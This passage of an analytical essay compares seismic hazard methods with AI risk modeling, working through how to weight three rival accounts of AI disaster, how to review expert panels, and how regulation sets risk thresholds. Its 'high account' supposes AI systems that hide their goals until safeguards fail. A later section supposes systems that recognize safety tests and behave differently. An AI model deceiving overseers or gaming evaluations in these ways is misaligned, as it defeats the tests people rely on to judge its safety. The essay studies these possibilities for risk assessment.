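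Pathways may also depend on each other. If one advance in AI makes both a cyberattack and sabotage by a misaligned system possible, the two disasters will tend to occur in the same futures. The chance of at least one is then between 2 and 3 percent, depending on how much they overlap. Shared causes affect the chance of several disasters even more, as they did for the 100 plants with one unknown hazard curve.

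A sum over pathways also leaves out any pathway that nobody has thought of. The event-chain formula can include a "leak" term for unmodeled causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, whose discussion suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on total risk.

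### Three accounts of one harm

Suppose three research groups estimate the chance that a misaligned AI system will cause a disaster in the next ten years. The group with the lowest estimate thinks training rarely produces dangerous goals. The middle group thinks such goals do appear but safeguards usually stop the harm. The group with the highest estimate thinks capable systems learn to hide their goals until the safeguards no longer work. An evaluation team gives these views weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

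| Account | Weight | Chance of disaster | Weight × chance | Share of the mean | Mean if the team drops this account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| High | 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 80% | 0.56% |

The mean is 2.5 percent and the median is 1 percent. The high account has a tenth of the weight but contributes 80 percent of the mean. The top branch of the six-branch example has a weaker effect on its mean, because its highest and lowest branches differ by a factor of 27, while the highest and lowest of the three accounts differ by a factor of 2,000.

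The result therefore depends heavily on the summary statistic. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives 0.21 percent, less than a tenth of the ordinary mean. If the weights are probabilities, only the ordinary mean is the team's estimate of the probability of disaster, for the same reasons that apply to the mean hazard.

A decision-maker who sees only "2.5 percent" would not know that none of the accounts gives that figure, or that the argument is almost entirely about the high account. The low account's figure could be ten times larger and the mean would still round to 2.5 percent. Lowering the high account's weight to 0.05 and giving the difference to the middle account would reduce the mean to 1.6 percent. The decision-maker should see the mean, the three accounts with their weights and the reasons for them, and the last two columns of the table. It would also help to know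 what evidence could confirm or rule out the high account, since confirming it would raise the mean to 20 percent and ruling it out would cut the mean to 0.56 percent.

If good evidence is likely within two years, it may be worth taking a costly but reversible precaution until the evidence arrives, such as delaying the use of AI systems in power grids.

### Which SSHAC rules would help

In a SSHAC study, a model's advocates do not set its weight, and this rule seems easy to apply to AI threat models. Advocates of the three accounts would present their cases and answer challenges, and other people would decide the weights. In SaferAI's study, the nine experts both argued for their estimates and supplied the numbers that were averaged. The superforecasters who questioned them were closer to evaluators, but they did not set the weights. Forecasters could perhaps serve on an evaluation team,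 though Jackson and colleagues report doubts about whether general forecasting skill extends to highly technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of an attack. They also note that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, so some would have to change roles during a study, as ground-motion experts do.

The rule about indefensible models is harder to apply. A seismologist can reject a ground-motion equation that disagrees with recordings, but few observations could contradict an account of a disaster that has not happened. Giving an indefensible account a token weight is unsafe because even a small weight can have a large effect on the mean. If the team gave the high account a weight of 0.01 and moved the rest of its weight to the middle account, the mean would be 0.8 percent, and the high account would still supply a quarter of it. Wisakanto and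 colleagues offer one kind of technical reason for a low estimate, which is evidence that a system lacks an ability the account requires. That evidence may not apply to the next version of the system.

LLM-simulated experts show how shared assumptions can distort a panel. SaferAI's five simulated experts were all Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a different career description. They disagreed less among themselves than the humans did, which could reflect real agreement or a common origin. If an analyst pooled them with the nine humans and weighted everyone equally, the simulated experts would have 36 percent of the total weight. Treating them as one expert would give them 10 percent. The copy test favors a weight close to 10 percent, unless the analyst can show that the personas bring separate evidence.

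Steps within a single model can also share assumptions. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, but Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat such quantities as independent. Suppose each of the four quantities in SaferAI's formula has a lognormal distribution and is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the mean risk is 2.6 times the median. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 47 times the median. SaferAI keeps some of this dependence by drawing all the quantities from one expert at a time, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. It does not model the likely increase in attackers as success becomes easier.

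Collecting published threat models has the same weakness as collecting published ground-motion equations, because the spread depends on who happened to publish. A team could also take one well-developed account and scale it, as seismologists do with a backbone model. With a central estimate of 1 percent, outer branches ten times lower and higher, and the usual weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185, the mean is 2.5 percent, which coincidentally matches the mean for the three accounts. The factor of ten is difficult to choose because AI modelers have no set of measured disasters comparable to the data the European hazard team used to measure how much well-recorded regions differ. Every scaled copy would also follow the same chain of events, so the team would still need accounts with different chains.

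AI modelers already write down their reasons. SaferAI's experts gave a rationale with each estimate, and the tool by Wisakanto and colleagues has a log for assumptions, evidence and possible biases. But unlike a SSHAC team, an AI team may be unable to publish everything, because a full account of where a power grid's defenses are weakest could help an attacker. The workshop participants favored sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. Fewer outsiders could then check the weights, so the choice of reviewers would matter more.

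SaferAI had one specialist review each baseline model and another expert review all the values the LLM produced. It also tested a reviewer by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities and their rationales with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test was tiny, with only one reviewer and three errors, but a sponsor could run the same test on a SSHAC review panel.

A participatory panel would go further by questioning the scenarios and the choice of experts before anyone produced numbers. AI companies would have to give it access to unreleased systems and internal test results. Wisakanto and colleagues write that in AI audits, internal auditors usually lack independence and external auditors usually struggle to get access. The workshop participants wanted outside evaluators who could challenge a developer's risk model using their own information, and they objected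 to one organization both providing services to a developer and auditing it. Reviewing how a team weighted rival accounts is also a different job from testing an AI system, which an evaluator could do well without seeing those weights.

### Where AI differs from earthquakes

Seismologists have catalogs of past earthquakes, but even these provide little evidence about the rarest shaking. AI modelers have some records of cyberattacks, though attackers conceal their failures and victims often conceal their losses. They have no past events for the worst harms. Climate and disease modelers sometimes weight models by how accurate their past predictions were. The workshop participants discussed this method as an example for AI, but it requires a record of outcomes to score the predictions against.

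Waiting for a record would not help much. Under the high account, there is an 89 percent chance that five years pass without a disaster. If they do, Bayes' rule lowers that account's weight only from 0.1 to 0.09, and the mean for a ten-year period falls from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. This assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely for AI.

The rate of earthquakes on a fault hardly changes during the life of a power plant, but AI threats can change much faster. On Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, the leading model in May 2024, GPT-4o, solved 12.5 percent of the tasks, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the threat changing in less than a year from AI that assisted individual attackers to AI agents that carried out multi-stage attacks on their own. Weights on AI threat models therefore need a date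 and a rule for revising them. Participants in the workshop generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system, should trigger a revision, and that a fixed schedule was not enough.

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* studies power grids, where conditions change by the hour, failures can occur together, and operators step in to limit the damage. These problems don't arise in the usual seismic hazard integral, but AI modelers face all three, since AI systems change, one system may serve many attackers, and defenders adapt. The grid study could average over about 71,000 half-hour records of past conditions, and at one threshold its result came within a factor of 1.5 of an independent estimate. AI modelers have no such records of how future systems will behave.

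Unlike a fault, an AI system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence that would separate the three accounts. Suppose a system passes a safety test, and the chance of passing was 99 percent under the low account and 90 percent under the middle account. If a system with hidden goals would pass only 10 percent of the time, the high account's weight drops to about 0.01 and the mean to 0.8 percent. If such a system can recognize the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the mean drops only to 2.4 percent, because passing is then almost no evidence against the high account, which matters most.

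The NRC specifies the annual frequencies at which a nuclear plant must report its hazard, so every team calculates the same quantity. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models, by contrast, calls for companies to estimate and model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither sets an acceptable yearly probability. SaferAI's models estimate dollars lost per year, while the survey of 272 experts covers harm over five years, so combining their results in one logic tree would require further assumptions. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance.

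Much of an AI threat model could be out of date before a Level 3 study ended. SaferAI's elicitation was much shorter, but it still took each expert up to a month of part-time work to cover a single kind of attack. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that fast-changing fields cannot wait for human panels and tests LLMs as panelists instead. LLMs are fast and cheap, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since the LLM is built like the systems whose danger it is estimating. A Level 1 or 2 study seems a better fit for AI than Level 3. A small team could build a logic tree, keep it current, and hold a workshop when the result came to depend mainly on a contested node.

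### Whether to give a number at all

Some specialists think probabilities for such harms are misleading. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) use "ignorance" for cases where analysts do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and cannot give a meaningful probability or even a meaningful range. A disaster caused by hidden goals in a future AI system may be such a case. Participants in the 2026 workshop were also skeptical of detailed models built on sparse data, because extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy.

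SaferAI replies that when experts use numbers, they can see exactly where they disagree, and their estimates can be checked against what happens. If a model predicts ten times more damage from cyberattacks and losses stay flat, its builders have to explain why, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm could fit almost any result. The same safeguard can also come out as the most helpful in two models with very different totals, which may be all a decision requires. A company that releases an AI system without putting a number on the risk has still acted as if the risk were acceptable.

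The reply is persuasive for cyberattacks, where yearly losses could reveal a large error, but weaker for disasters that have never happened. Reporting an order of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, removes some false precision. In the three-account example, doubling or halving the high account's probability gives a mean of 4.5 or 1.5 percent, so "between 1 and 10 percent" would still be correct. But if the experts cannot say whether the high account deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.001, the mean could be 2.5 or 0.6 percent, so even the order of magnitude is in doubt. The team could then show the three accounts without weights, and the decision-maker could look for precautions that are worth their cost under the middle account and would still help if the high account were true.
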